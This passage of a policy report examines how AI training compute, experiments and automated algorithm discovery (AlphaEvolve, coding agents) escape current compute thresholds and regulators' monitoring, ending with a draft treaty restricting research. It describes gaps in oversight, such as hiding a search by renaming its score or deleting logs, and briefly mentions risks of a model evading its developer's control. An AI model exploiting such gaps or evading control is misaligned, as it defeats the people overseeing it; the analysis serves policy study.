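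DeepMind's analysis contained mistakes too. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 245 of the results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and found that DeepMind's fitted equation didn't match them. The equation implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, not the 20 that DeepMind had used. The fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding in the published figures made the mismatch worse. Their corrected fit gave about 20. DeepMind's other two methods had already given roughly the right answer, so the mistake had little effect.

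### Which side of the line the discovery falls on

Chinchilla's training run was about 58 times larger than the 10^22 FLOP that separates small-scale from large-scale experiments. The nine fixed budgets were all below that line, the largest by a factor of more than three. A few runs in the other set may have crossed it, because a model with 10 billion parameters passes 10^22 FLOP after about 167 billion tokens. There can't have been many. Barnett's estimate for all the experiments behind the rule, 1.05×10^23 FLOP, leaves room for at most ten runs of that size. (His figure must exclude Chinchilla itself, which used more than five times as much.)

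The project was a large-scale experiment, but the rule didn't depend on its large runs. The runs at fixed compute budgets alone gave an exponent of 0.49. Porian's team later recovered the rule from over 900 training runs, comparing models at budgets of up to about 2.6×10^19 FLOP. A run of that size takes a little over two hours on a machine with eight H100s. If Kaplan's largest model trained for the standard length, it used about 1.2×10^21 FLOP, more than 40 times as much. Kaplan's team had enough compute to find the rule, but it made several choices that suited large models better than small ones.

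Porian's team knew which answer to look for, though. In 2022 developers had two conflicting rules, each supported by curves that fitted its own data well, and choosing the wrong one could waste much of a very expensive training run. Chinchilla gave them a direct comparison at full scale.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have required approval for the Chinchilla run but not for the runs at the nine fixed compute budgets. A refusal might have delayed adoption of the Chinchilla scaling rule. But any company about to train a flagship model could have tested the rule in that run, since it had to choose a model size anyway. A regulator can't block a rule's confirmation separately from its first use when both happen in the same run.

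### Reinforcement learning with more compute

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Researchers know much less about how this scales than about pre-training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours studying it, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that solved mathematics problems. They describe the pass rate R after training with compute C as

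R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the initial pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches during training. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the pass rate rises.

A made-up example shows why the ceiling matters. Suppose two methods both start at a pass rate of 20% and have B = 1. The quick method has a ceiling of 50% and a C_mid of 1,000 chip-hours, while the slow one has a ceiling of 60% and a C_mid of 4,000. After 2,000 chip-hours, the quick method has reached 40% and the slow one 33%. Their pass rates are equal at 8,000 chip-hours, and by 100,000 the slow method is ahead, at about 58% to 50%. A laboratory that stopped its tests at 2,000 chip-hours would have wrongly chosen the quick method, which has the lower pass rate at large scale.

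Khatri's team found cases where early results were a poor guide to final performance. With few problems per training step, models often did better early on but levelled off at a lower performance. Letting the model write longer answers slowed its early progress but raised its final pass rate. The team ran their first comparisons at 3,500 to 4,000 chip-hours, partly because some set-ups became unstable beyond that.

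They also had to coordinate two groups of chips, one generating answers and the other updating the model. In a common arrangement, the generating chips finish a whole batch of answers before the other group starts work, so some chips sit idle. The team instead kept the generating chips running continuously and sent them each new version of the model immediately, even in the middle of an answer. This reached about the same ceiling with less compute. The two groups run different software, and small rounding differences between them can disrupt training. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

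The precise arithmetic seemed almost unnecessary in the team's finished recipe. When they removed one component at a time, in runs of 16,000 chip-hours each, most versions reached similar ceilings, including the one without it. But it helped again when they trained a larger mixture-of-experts model, so a team with only the small model might have dropped it.

Khatri and colleagues also found that good recipes scale predictably. In their longest run, of 100,000 chip-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely matched the second half. If that holds generally, researchers can compare methods in shorter runs and need fewer long ones. But they extrapolated over only a doubling of compute, and their fits usually left out the first 1,500 chip-hours because early results are unreliable. Even a short test therefore needs far more compute than a run in an optimiser contest.

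The team reported compute in chip-hours, not FLOP. If each chip sustained 10^14 FLOP/s, a slow rate for this hardware, the longest run used 3.6×10^22 FLOP and a run of 16,000 chip-hours used about 6×10^21. Most of the comparisons would then fall below 10^22 FLOP and the final demonstration above it, as with Chinchilla.

### How laboratories divide their compute

The final training run of a released model uses only a small part of a laboratory's research compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that 9.6% of that went to the final training runs of its released models. The rest paid for experiments of various sizes, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released.

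The total comes from documents shown to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. They listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which doubles the research figure. The cost of the final runs is also uncertain. For GPT-4.5, probably the most expensive, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low end of every range gives a cost of $130 million, and the high end gives nearly $1.2 billion.

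The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu combined those totals with estimates for the companies' models.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
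| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These shares measure spending, not FLOP. Chips often sit idle during experiments because jobs fail or researchers must examine results before starting the next run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one family of video models, without which it would be about 12%.

Newer figures for OpenAI give totals but no comparable split. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* puts OpenAI's projected spending on research compute in 2025 at about $9 billion. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on all compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

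GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used more in total once experiments are included. A regulator who looked only at final runs would have concluded that OpenAI needed less compute than before.

### What outsiders can learn about a cluster

Large experiments leave far more evidence than small ones, but each kind of evidence answers only part of what a regulator needs to know.

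| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Who bought how many chips | Who uses them now, and for what |
| Checks on cloud customers | Who rents chips, how many and for how long | What the customer runs, and what it rents elsewhere |
| Power use, building permits and satellite images | Where large data centres are and roughly how many chips they can run | Who uses the chips, and for what |
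| On-site audits | Job records, code and saved models | Anything deleted, mislabelled or done at another site |

Sales records for AI hardware often identify a cloud company instead of the developer renting from it. OpenAI owned very little AI hardware in 2024 and rented nearly all its compute, and MiniMax rents all its research compute. SpaceX lets Anthropic and Google use some of its capacity, according to Epoch AI. A regulator would need the cloud company's customer records to find out who is responsible for the work.

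A company can't easily hide a data centre. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* describes using permit data and other sources to track data centres' computing capacity, power use and construction. If a company discloses its total electrical capacity, as OpenAI has, outsiders can use that figure to estimate its computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* does this. Such outside estimates are rough. The one for GPT-4.5's cluster, based partly on satellite images, ranges from 40,000 to 100,000 chips.

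None of this reveals what the chips are doing, and a company can switch them within hours between running experiments, training a flagship model and answering users' questions. Power use offers some hints, because a long training run keeps the chips steadily busy, while demand from users probably rises and falls over the day. But a company can fill the quiet hours with experiments. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from serving users, because many of the chips in a training run are generating answers.

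A regulator who could see the whole computation might still be unable to tell an experiment from a final run, since the difference often depends on what the company does afterwards. A developer may release the model from an experiment that goes well, or treat a final run as an expensive experiment if the model disappoints. The draft treaty avoids this problem by applying to any training run above a given size, whatever its purpose.

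An auditor with access to the site can do better by comparing two estimates of compute. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes one method based on hardware and another based on the model's parameters. Suppose a company runs 10,000 of the illustrative chips for 100 days, each sustaining 4×10^14 FLOP/s. The hardware could have performed about 3.5×10^25 FLOP. The company declares one model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, which accounts for 1.2×10^25 FLOP (6 × parameters × tokens). The auditor then has to ask how the company used the other 2.3×10^25 FLOP. It may have gone to experiments, failed runs or a service for users, but it is also enough to train a second model above the EU's threshold.

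Smaller projects can easily go unnoticed in such a gap. Training Chinchilla would take about 580 of the illustrative chips for a month, and Khatri's whole study would take a similar number. That is roughly 1% of the cluster that trained GPT-4.5. A run far above 10^22 FLOP can be hard to spot inside a large company, though it would stand out at a university.

### How the law treats experiments

All the thresholds in current law apply to the compute used for a particular model, so a company doesn't have to add up the compute from its experiments. It could run a thousand experiments at 10^23 FLOP each, or 10^26 in total, without training any model that passes the EU's or the American thresholds.

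In the EU, compute seems to count only if it went into the model. The Commission's guidelines count the original model's compute when a company makes a distilled or compressed version, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). By the same logic, an experiment's compute should count if the developer continues training a model from that experiment. An experiment used only to choose a learning rate probably doesn't count, because nothing from it goes into the final model. Synthetic text from an experiment is a harder case, because the final model may learn from it directly.

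In the EU, a company may have to notify the Commission of a training run that it later abandons. A provider must give notice within two weeks of when a model meets the 10^25 threshold or the provider expects it to, and must include its compute estimate and method, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. But the act exempts research models, so its duties to test and report would have little to apply to.

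California's compute total includes later training of the same model but not separate experiments. The law covers a developer that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A company that starts a run intended to pass 10^26 FLOP and abandons it halfway is therefore a frontier developer. It wouldn't have to publish a transparency report on the abandoned model, because that duty begins at deployment. The same reading probably applies to New York's matching act from January 2027.

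A regulator could often find the cluster and, with an audit, work out what it was being used for, but none of these laws would let the regulator stop a large experiment because of what researchers might learn from it.

### Reporting total research compute

A regulator could close part of this gap by requiring large developers to report all the compute they use for research each year, including experiments and abandoned runs. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute other than final training runs, which would buy about 2.25 billion chip-hours at $2 each. Even at only 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, those hours would provide about 8×10^26 FLOP, eight times California's threshold.

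A declared total would also make undeclared runs harder to hide, because an auditor could check it against cloud bills and hardware and ask the company to explain any difference. If compute limits how fast methods improve, which the Epoch AI essay describes as plausible but unproven, the regulator could treat a sharp rise in research compute as a sign that thresholds may soon need revising.

Developers would object to the cost of reporting. A total in FLOP would be expensive to produce, because the company would have to know how fully each of thousands of jobs used its chips. Chip-hours for each type of chip would be much easier to report, since cloud companies already bill for them. Splitting the total into experiments, synthetic data and final runs takes more judgement, and companies would divide it differently. Outsiders don't know, for example, how OpenAI separates "training" from "research"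 in its own accounts.

Confidentiality is a more serious objection. As Denain and Wu point out, a rival that learns which experiments worked could copy the results for a fraction of the original cost. A detailed report might also reveal that a company was about to train a new flagship model. These are good reasons to leave out the content of experiments and to let companies file in confidence, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold a single annual total. MiniMax and Z.ai published their spending on research compute in order to sell shares.

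The total would still be a poor measure of what a company had discovered. One developer could report 10^27 FLOP of experiments that mostly failed, while another could use 10^23 FLOP and find something as useful as the Chinchilla rule.

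## Automated algorithm discovery

In automated algorithm discovery, software generates ideas for better training methods, usually with a language model, then writes the code, runs the experiments and decides what to try next. Google has used this method to shorten Gemini's training time, and Anthropic and OpenAI claim that AI systems now do a growing part of their research. Most of the evidence comes from these companies, and economists disagree about how far the process can go without more computing power for experiments.

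### How the loop works

A search starts with a working program and a scoring function, which is a second program that measures how good any version of the first one is. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop that Google DeepMind built around its Gemini models:

1. **Propose.** Software picks a program from a database and puts it in a prompt, along with other good programs and their scores. A language model suggests a change.
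2. **Implement.** The software edits the program accordingly.
3. **Test.** The scoring function runs the new program and grades it.
4. **Select.** The software stores promising programs with their scores and builds on them in later rounds.

The loop then repeats, often thousands of times. In one example, the program trains an image classifier. The prompt contains an older version of the program, with 79.6% accuracy, and the current one, with 86.2%. The language model suggests adding three more blocks of layers and replacing the Adam optimiser with AdamW, and explains why in plain English.

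The loop uses compute to propose candidates and to test them. Running a language model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion active parameters that handles 20,000 tokens per proposal would use 4×10^15 FLOP on each one. A five-minute test on one chip that sustains 4×10^14 FLOP/s takes 1.2×10^17 FLOP, or 30 times as much. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 compute-hours testing a single candidate. On the same chip, that would take 1.4×10^20 FLOP, or 36,000 times as much as the proposal. But an agent that uses two million tokens on one idea takes 4×10^17 FLOP, more than the five-minute test.

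With a better proposer, a search needs fewer proposals and can test each one for longer. FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system, needed millions of proposals, so each test had to finish within 20 minutes on one ordinary processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands and can test each one for hours on AI chips. It can also start with easy tests and run the harder ones only on candidates that do well. Suppose 1,000 candidates get one chip-hour each, the best 100 get another ten hours each, and the best ten get another 100 hours each. The search takes 3,000 chip-hours, whereas giving every candidate the longest test would take 100,000.

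Even in that more wasteful search, which would use about 1.4×10^23 FLOP in total, no single run would come near the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts to require approval. An automated search is therefore often a large collection of small experiments.

### From architecture search to AlphaEvolve

Early searches used nearly all their compute to test designs. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2017) used a small network to propose designs for larger ones and rewarded the small network when a design performed well. They had to train 12,800 designs to test them.

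Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched for a better optimiser. They started from AdamW's code, changed it at random and kept the versions that trained small models well. The search produced Lion, which changes each parameter x as follows (leaving out weight decay):

x_new = x − α × sign(β₁m + (1 − β₁)g)

Here g is the current gradient, m is a running average of past gradients and α is the step size, both as in Adam, and β₁ sets how much weight m gets relative to g. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every parameter moves the same distance. Lion doesn't keep Adam's second running average, so it uses less memory.

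DiscoRL, from DeepMind, applies the idea to reinforcement learning by adjusting a single learning rule instead of proposing separate candidates. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, Oh and colleagues (2025) represented this rule as a neural network. Many agents learned by the rule in many simulated environments, and the software kept adjusting it in the direction that increased their reward. The resulting rule beat hand-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games.

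These systems searched a space that people had defined in advance, whereas AlphaEvolve can rewrite hundreds of lines of ordinary code in any programming language.

### What AlphaEvolve changed at Google

Its best-documented contribution to training is a faster *kernel*, a small program that performs one kind of calculation on a chip. Training Gemini involves multiplying matrices too large for the chip's fast memory, so the kernel divides them into tiles and works through these one at a time. Larger tiles require fewer fetches from main memory but more fast memory. In a simple scheme for two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, the chip fetches each number 32 times with 128 by 128 tiles and 16 times with 256 by 256 tiles, which take four times as much fast memory. If the matrix doesn't divide evenly, some tiles are partly empty and the chip wastes time on them.

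AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for dividing up the matrices. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which announced the system, the new rule sped up the kernel by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If 23% faster means that the kernel does 1.23 times as much work per second, its running time fell by 19%. For that to save 1% of total training time, the kernel must have accounted for about 5% of the total, which is also the most that any speedup of the kernel could have saved.

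The company also credits AlphaEvolve with:

- a speedup of up to 32.5% in a version of the FlashAttention kernel;
- a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources;
- a simpler circuit for matrix multiplication, which Google added to the design of an upcoming AI chip.

A 1% cut in training time is tiny next to estimates that compute requirements fall threefold or tenfold a year. Google would need about 69 such cuts to halve it. But the automated search took days, while experts used to need weeks for the same work, so a company can repeat it for many kernels.

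These gains also do little to weaken a compute threshold. Dividing a multiplication into different tiles doesn't change the number of useful operations, so Gemini would count as the same size as before. Like FlashAttention, a faster kernel mainly weakens a hardware cap. AlphaEvolve did find methods that use fewer multiplications, and it improved on the best known algorithms for 14 matrix multiplication problems. For two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers, its method needs 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method of 1969. This saves 2%, and Google DeepMind doesn't claim to have used the method in training.

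People still have to specify what these searches should look for. Google DeepMind says it set up most of its mathematical experiments in hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out how to specify what they wanted. They often discovered a missing constraint only after seeing the first results. Specifying the goal is also difficult in a search for better training methods, because a program that lowers a small model's loss in a five-minute training run may be useless in a long one.

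Google has since turned AlphaEvolve into a product, announcing its general release in July 2026 in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026). The payments company Klarna reportedly used it to test nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks and doubled the throughput of one of its largest training pipelines. This claim comes from a customer endorsement in a sales announcement, which gives no baseline for the pipeline's efficiency.

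### Agents that run their own training experiments

In 2026 automated algorithm discovery became simple enough for one person to run. Karpathy's *autoresearch* gives a coding agent a short program that trains a small language model. The agent edits the program, trains the model for five minutes on one chip and keeps the change if the model predicts unseen text better. Otherwise it undoes the change and tries another. At 12 experiments an hour, it can run about a hundred overnight. Prime Intellect's agents did similar work on a larger scale.

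Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a more open-ended project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Each method was measured by the share it closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full potential. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. Agents powered by Claude closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

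### How far the laboratories say they have got

Four measures from 2026 give some idea of how much research companies have automated. All four are self-reported.

| Measure | Definition | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training-code task | How much faster Claude makes a program that trains a small model, while still passing the same correctness checks | About 3× in May 2025, about 52× in April 2026 |
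| Anthropic's index of AI-led research | Share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August 2026 |
| OpenAI's use of coding models | Growth in the share of research compute spent on running models for internal coding | 100-fold in six months, reported in July 2026 |
| OpenAI's "automated research intern" | A system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction | Reached, according to OpenAI in September 2026 |

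The 52× speedup depends on how inefficient the starting program was, so it isn't directly comparable to AlphaEvolve's 1%. A program that uses 1% of a chip's capacity can become 52 times faster by using 52%, without removing any operations. A large training run that already uses 40% of capacity can't get more than 2.5 times faster this way. Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a real training speedup and recommends comparing results on the same task. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×, so the improvement in Claude is real, even though the multiple can't be applied elsewhere.

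Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26% figure. A different judge might draw the line between leading and assisting elsewhere, which would change the level and perhaps the trend. Outsiders can learn little from OpenAI's 100-fold growth without a starting point, because it could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1% of research compute or from 0.5% to 50%. OpenAI also found that over half of its successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention, as Help Net Security reported in September 2026.

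### Faster work without proportionally faster progress

Some of the evidence against a large acceleration comes from Anthropic too. The company has found no sustained twofold acceleration in progress, although the median respondent in its March 2026 survey of 130 research staff estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude as they would without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true effect on output was somewhat lower, and cites research showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

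Both findings can be true if Claude speeds up only some of the work. Suppose writing code and running experiments take half of a project's time, and AI makes that half ten times faster. The project then takes 55% as long as before, a speedup of only 1.8×. Anthropic has seen this in practice, as Claude writes so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

Choosing what to investigate seems harder to automate than doing the investigation. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had made an unhelpful choice and asked Claude models what they would have done instead. A separate Claude judged the answers, knowing how each session ended. It preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions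 only about 20% of the time.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers, and were therefore best placed to judge, rejected both results. A check on one of the papers with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and newer models have come out since. Still, this is one of the few tests in which neither an AI company nor an AI model graded the work.

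Agents may also run out of easy improvements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a study by METR, a research organisation, in which an agent tried to speed up the training of the small GPT model used in the optimiser contest. It found savings cheaply at first, but its results levelled off after it had spent a few thousand dollars on models and chips. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, according to interviews, but their returns fell much less as spending rose. The agent's results come from a single run, so another agent or a better search strategy might get further.

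### The dispute over compute for experiments

If companies could run unlimited numbers of capable AI researchers, they might still lack the chips to test the researchers' ideas. Economists express the problem through the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for research effort F:

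F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is research compute, L is the labour of people or AI systems, and γ is the weight on compute. The table shows how research effort changes if labour grows a hundredfold while compute stays fixed and the two have equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2.0× |
| 1 | 10× |
| 2.58 | 35× |

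When σ is below 1, extra labour can raise research effort only up to a limit. With σ at 0.5, even infinite labour can at most double it. When σ is above 1, more labour can keep raising research effort, because careful thought can replace experiments.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, from the compute and hiring choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies buy much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, compute and labor are probably easy to substitute. Their first model gave σ = 2.58.

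Their second model counts experiments near the scale of the largest models, instead of raw compute:

E = x × K_res/K_tra

K_res is research compute, K_tra is the compute for training frontier models, and x is the benefit of learning from smaller experiments. If researchers can learn as much from runs a thousand times smaller, x is 1,000. As frontier models grow, the same research compute is enough for fewer of these experiments. The estimate of σ in this model is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

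The models give different results because they measure the price of research differently. One measure is the price of a computing operation, which fell a great deal relative to wages. Another is the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages. In both cases, wages made up a shrinking share of spending. This suggests that companies were replacing people with compute if the price of research fell, or that they needed the experiments and paid for them despite the higher price if it rose.

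The data can't show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. A constant error in that fraction doesn't affect the estimate of σ. But if the fraction changed over time, the second result could be badly wrong, because the assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year.

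Treating x as fixed also ignores the possibility that AI might change it. If AI systems become better than people at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, x will rise and the same chips will support more research. Such predictions are difficult to make. Moonshot, for example, found some of Muon's problems only after scaling it up.

Epoch AI has raised scale dependence as a separate reason for doubt. If much of the historical gain from new methods appeared only because training runs grew, automated researchers with a fixed amount of compute can't expect to repeat it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* replies that researchers may have found methods that favour large runs because they expected large runs. If compute stopped growing, people or AI systems would have a reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as university laboratories already do. No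 experiment has yet shown how much progress that search would produce.

The same paper estimates whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration without growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. It multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of better methods on capability) > 1

The paper sets the first quantity at 1, because methods and research effort both grew about threefold a year. It estimates the last at 6.5, with capability measured on an index from Epoch AI. The middle quantity would therefore have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8. Even taking Anthropic's fourfold productivity estimate at face value, the gain per point is 4^(1/16), or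 about 9%.

The gap between 9% and 15% depends on uncertain estimates. The calculation uses the 2024 estimate that methods improve 3× a year. With the Epoch AI essay's figure of 10×, and everything else unchanged, the required increase falls to about 7%, below the reported 9%. On the other hand, the fourfold figure is probably too high, and it describes people's output on their own tasks, which is only part of research effort. OpenAI's rapid growth in coding compute also suggests that research effort is now growing faster than threefold, which would raise the required increase. The paper calls its calibration very rough and doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

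Newer theory hasn't resolved the matter either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes AI that gets cheaper to run from AI that can do more kinds of research tasks, but explicitly leaves limits on experimental compute to later work.

### Seeing, identifying and stopping an automated search

From outside, using the proposer looks like ordinary use of a coding model, because a company looking for a better optimiser sends code to a model and gets edited code back, as millions of programmers do. The tests look like any other small training jobs. A laboratory that runs its own model on its own chips doesn't even receive a bill from an outside supplier.

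An inspector with access to a company's records could follow the loop more easily than a human researcher's work. AlphaEvolve's database holds programs with their scores, and the prompts and replies can show why the model suggested a change. Companies also keep code histories, which record who or what made each edit, and they allocate chips to particular teams and jobs. The inspector could use these records to trace a new method from the first proposal to the training run that used it. A derivation in a notebook may leave no such trail. But a company can delete logs unless someone requires it to keep them, and the inspector may have to find the one program that matters among thousands that failed.

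A commercial service for algorithm discovery divides the records between the provider and the customer. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* describes a service in which Google supplies the language models, the program database and the software that writes the prompts. The customer supplies the scoring function, which Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius say can run anywhere. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, for example, used Google's models to write kernels and tested them on its own supercomputer. Google could see the candidate programs and their scores, but not necessarily the hardware or data used in a test.

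The scoring function is the best clue to a search's purpose. FM Logistic used AlphaEvolve to shorten the routes its staff travel in a warehouse, and a score based on distance is easy to tell from one based on a language model's loss. A regulator trying to find searches for better training methods could ask what the score measures before reading any code. But a score called "speed" could be used for a video game or a frontier model, and someone trying to hide the search's purpose could rename the score.

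The score also makes an important result easier to recognise than an important theorem, because the result comes with a measured improvement. That improvement may not hold in a larger model. The four existing laws give officials no more power to stop an automated search than to stop any other experiment.

### Duties that could use the records

California's SB 53 comes closest to covering this work. It requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The summaries cover dangers such as a model evading its developer's control. A company whose agents had halved the cost of training would have to mention it only if its own assessment linked it to such a danger. The law doesn't require companies to report how much research their models do or what the models have found.

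In the EU, a voluntary code of practice helps developers show that they meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that signatories consider when they look for such risks. This gives the Commission grounds to ask about a model's research abilities. But those questions still concern the risks of a particular model, and the act's exemption for research before a model goes on the market could cover a model that a company uses only internally.

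Regulators could require companies to report quantities they can already measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes that laboratories publish how quickly their methods are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances AI produces. An easier option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. Their answers would be subjective but would bear directly on the dispute over experiment compute, for which Whitfill and Wu had to rely on assumptions.

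Such a report should separate the compute spent on running models from the compute spent on testing their ideas. A company could double the number of AI researchers and barely change its training compute, or give the same number of agents ten times more chips for experiments. A single total for research compute would make these two changes hard to tell apart. The separation is not always simple, because in reinforcement learning a model generates answers and then trains on them, but a company could report those jobs as a separate category.

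Outsiders need a way to check the figures, and a pledge from September 2026 might provide one. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. Evaluators with access to code histories and agent logs could re-rate a sample of the work behind Anthropic's 26%, instead of relying on Claude's judgement. They could also compare the number of automated experiments with the chips allocated to them, and test whether a method found by an agent still works in a larger run.

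How useful the evaluators are will depend on what they may see and whom they may tell. An evaluator who can test a finished model but can't read research logs will learn little about how the company trained it. One who can read everything but must keep it confidential may be able to correct the company's figures but can't tell a regulator what has changed. The pledges are voluntary and don't by themselves give evaluators the power to stop a search.

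### Open-weight models on private hardware

All of these duties assume that a known company runs the loop. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without an account, so no supplier keeps a log of the prompts. The software for the rest of the loop is public too. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve among the open-source systems that followed AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another, which works with open-weight models and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. A private group no longer has to invent the software, although these benchmarks were small optimisation problems, not frontier training runs.

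The group still needs chips for both parts of the loop. A trillion-parameter model such as Kimi K2 takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. The standard machine for small experiments has eight H100s with 640 gigabytes of memory in total, so it can't hold the model. The group could use a second machine or a smaller model. It could also rent access to a strong model for the proposals and run only the tests in private, but that would again create records with the supplier.

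An automated search may find less when it uses a smaller model. Novikov and colleagues observed that better language models improved AlphaEvolve's results, whereas larger models did not improve FunSearch's. Limiting access to the most capable closed models could therefore slow a private group's search until an open-weight model of similar ability appears. Once that model is released, a regulator can't recall the copies, and the group can keep running the search without further contact with the developer.

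This matters most if labour can easily replace experiments, because a group with modest hardware could then get steadily better methods by running its agents for longer, without doing anything an inspector would notice. If labour cannot easily replace experiments, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model, the same agents would soon have more ideas than they could test at a useful scale. The group would then need a larger cluster or a company willing to try the method in its own training run.

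## Restricting research itself

If compute monitoring misses most discoveries, a government that wants to slow algorithmic progress could make some of the research illegal. The most complete plan for this is a draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. It would limit training runs and ban certain kinds of research. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

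Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they think limits on training would eventually fail without it. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling about threefold a year, inspectors will have to find smaller and smaller clusters, and in the end home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut compute requirements 7.2-fold, equal to about two years' progress. A method outside deep learning might need so little compute that the limits wouldn't matter.

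### What the draft treaty would prohibit

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. Many of those models are public and nobody can recall them, but a government can still try to prevent large modifications.

Anyone planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP would have to submit the code, the data and a compute estimate. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only whitelisted model designs, optimisers, and ways of selecting or generating training data. Inspectors would check the code against the whitelist, so they wouldn't have to rely on the FLOP count alone.

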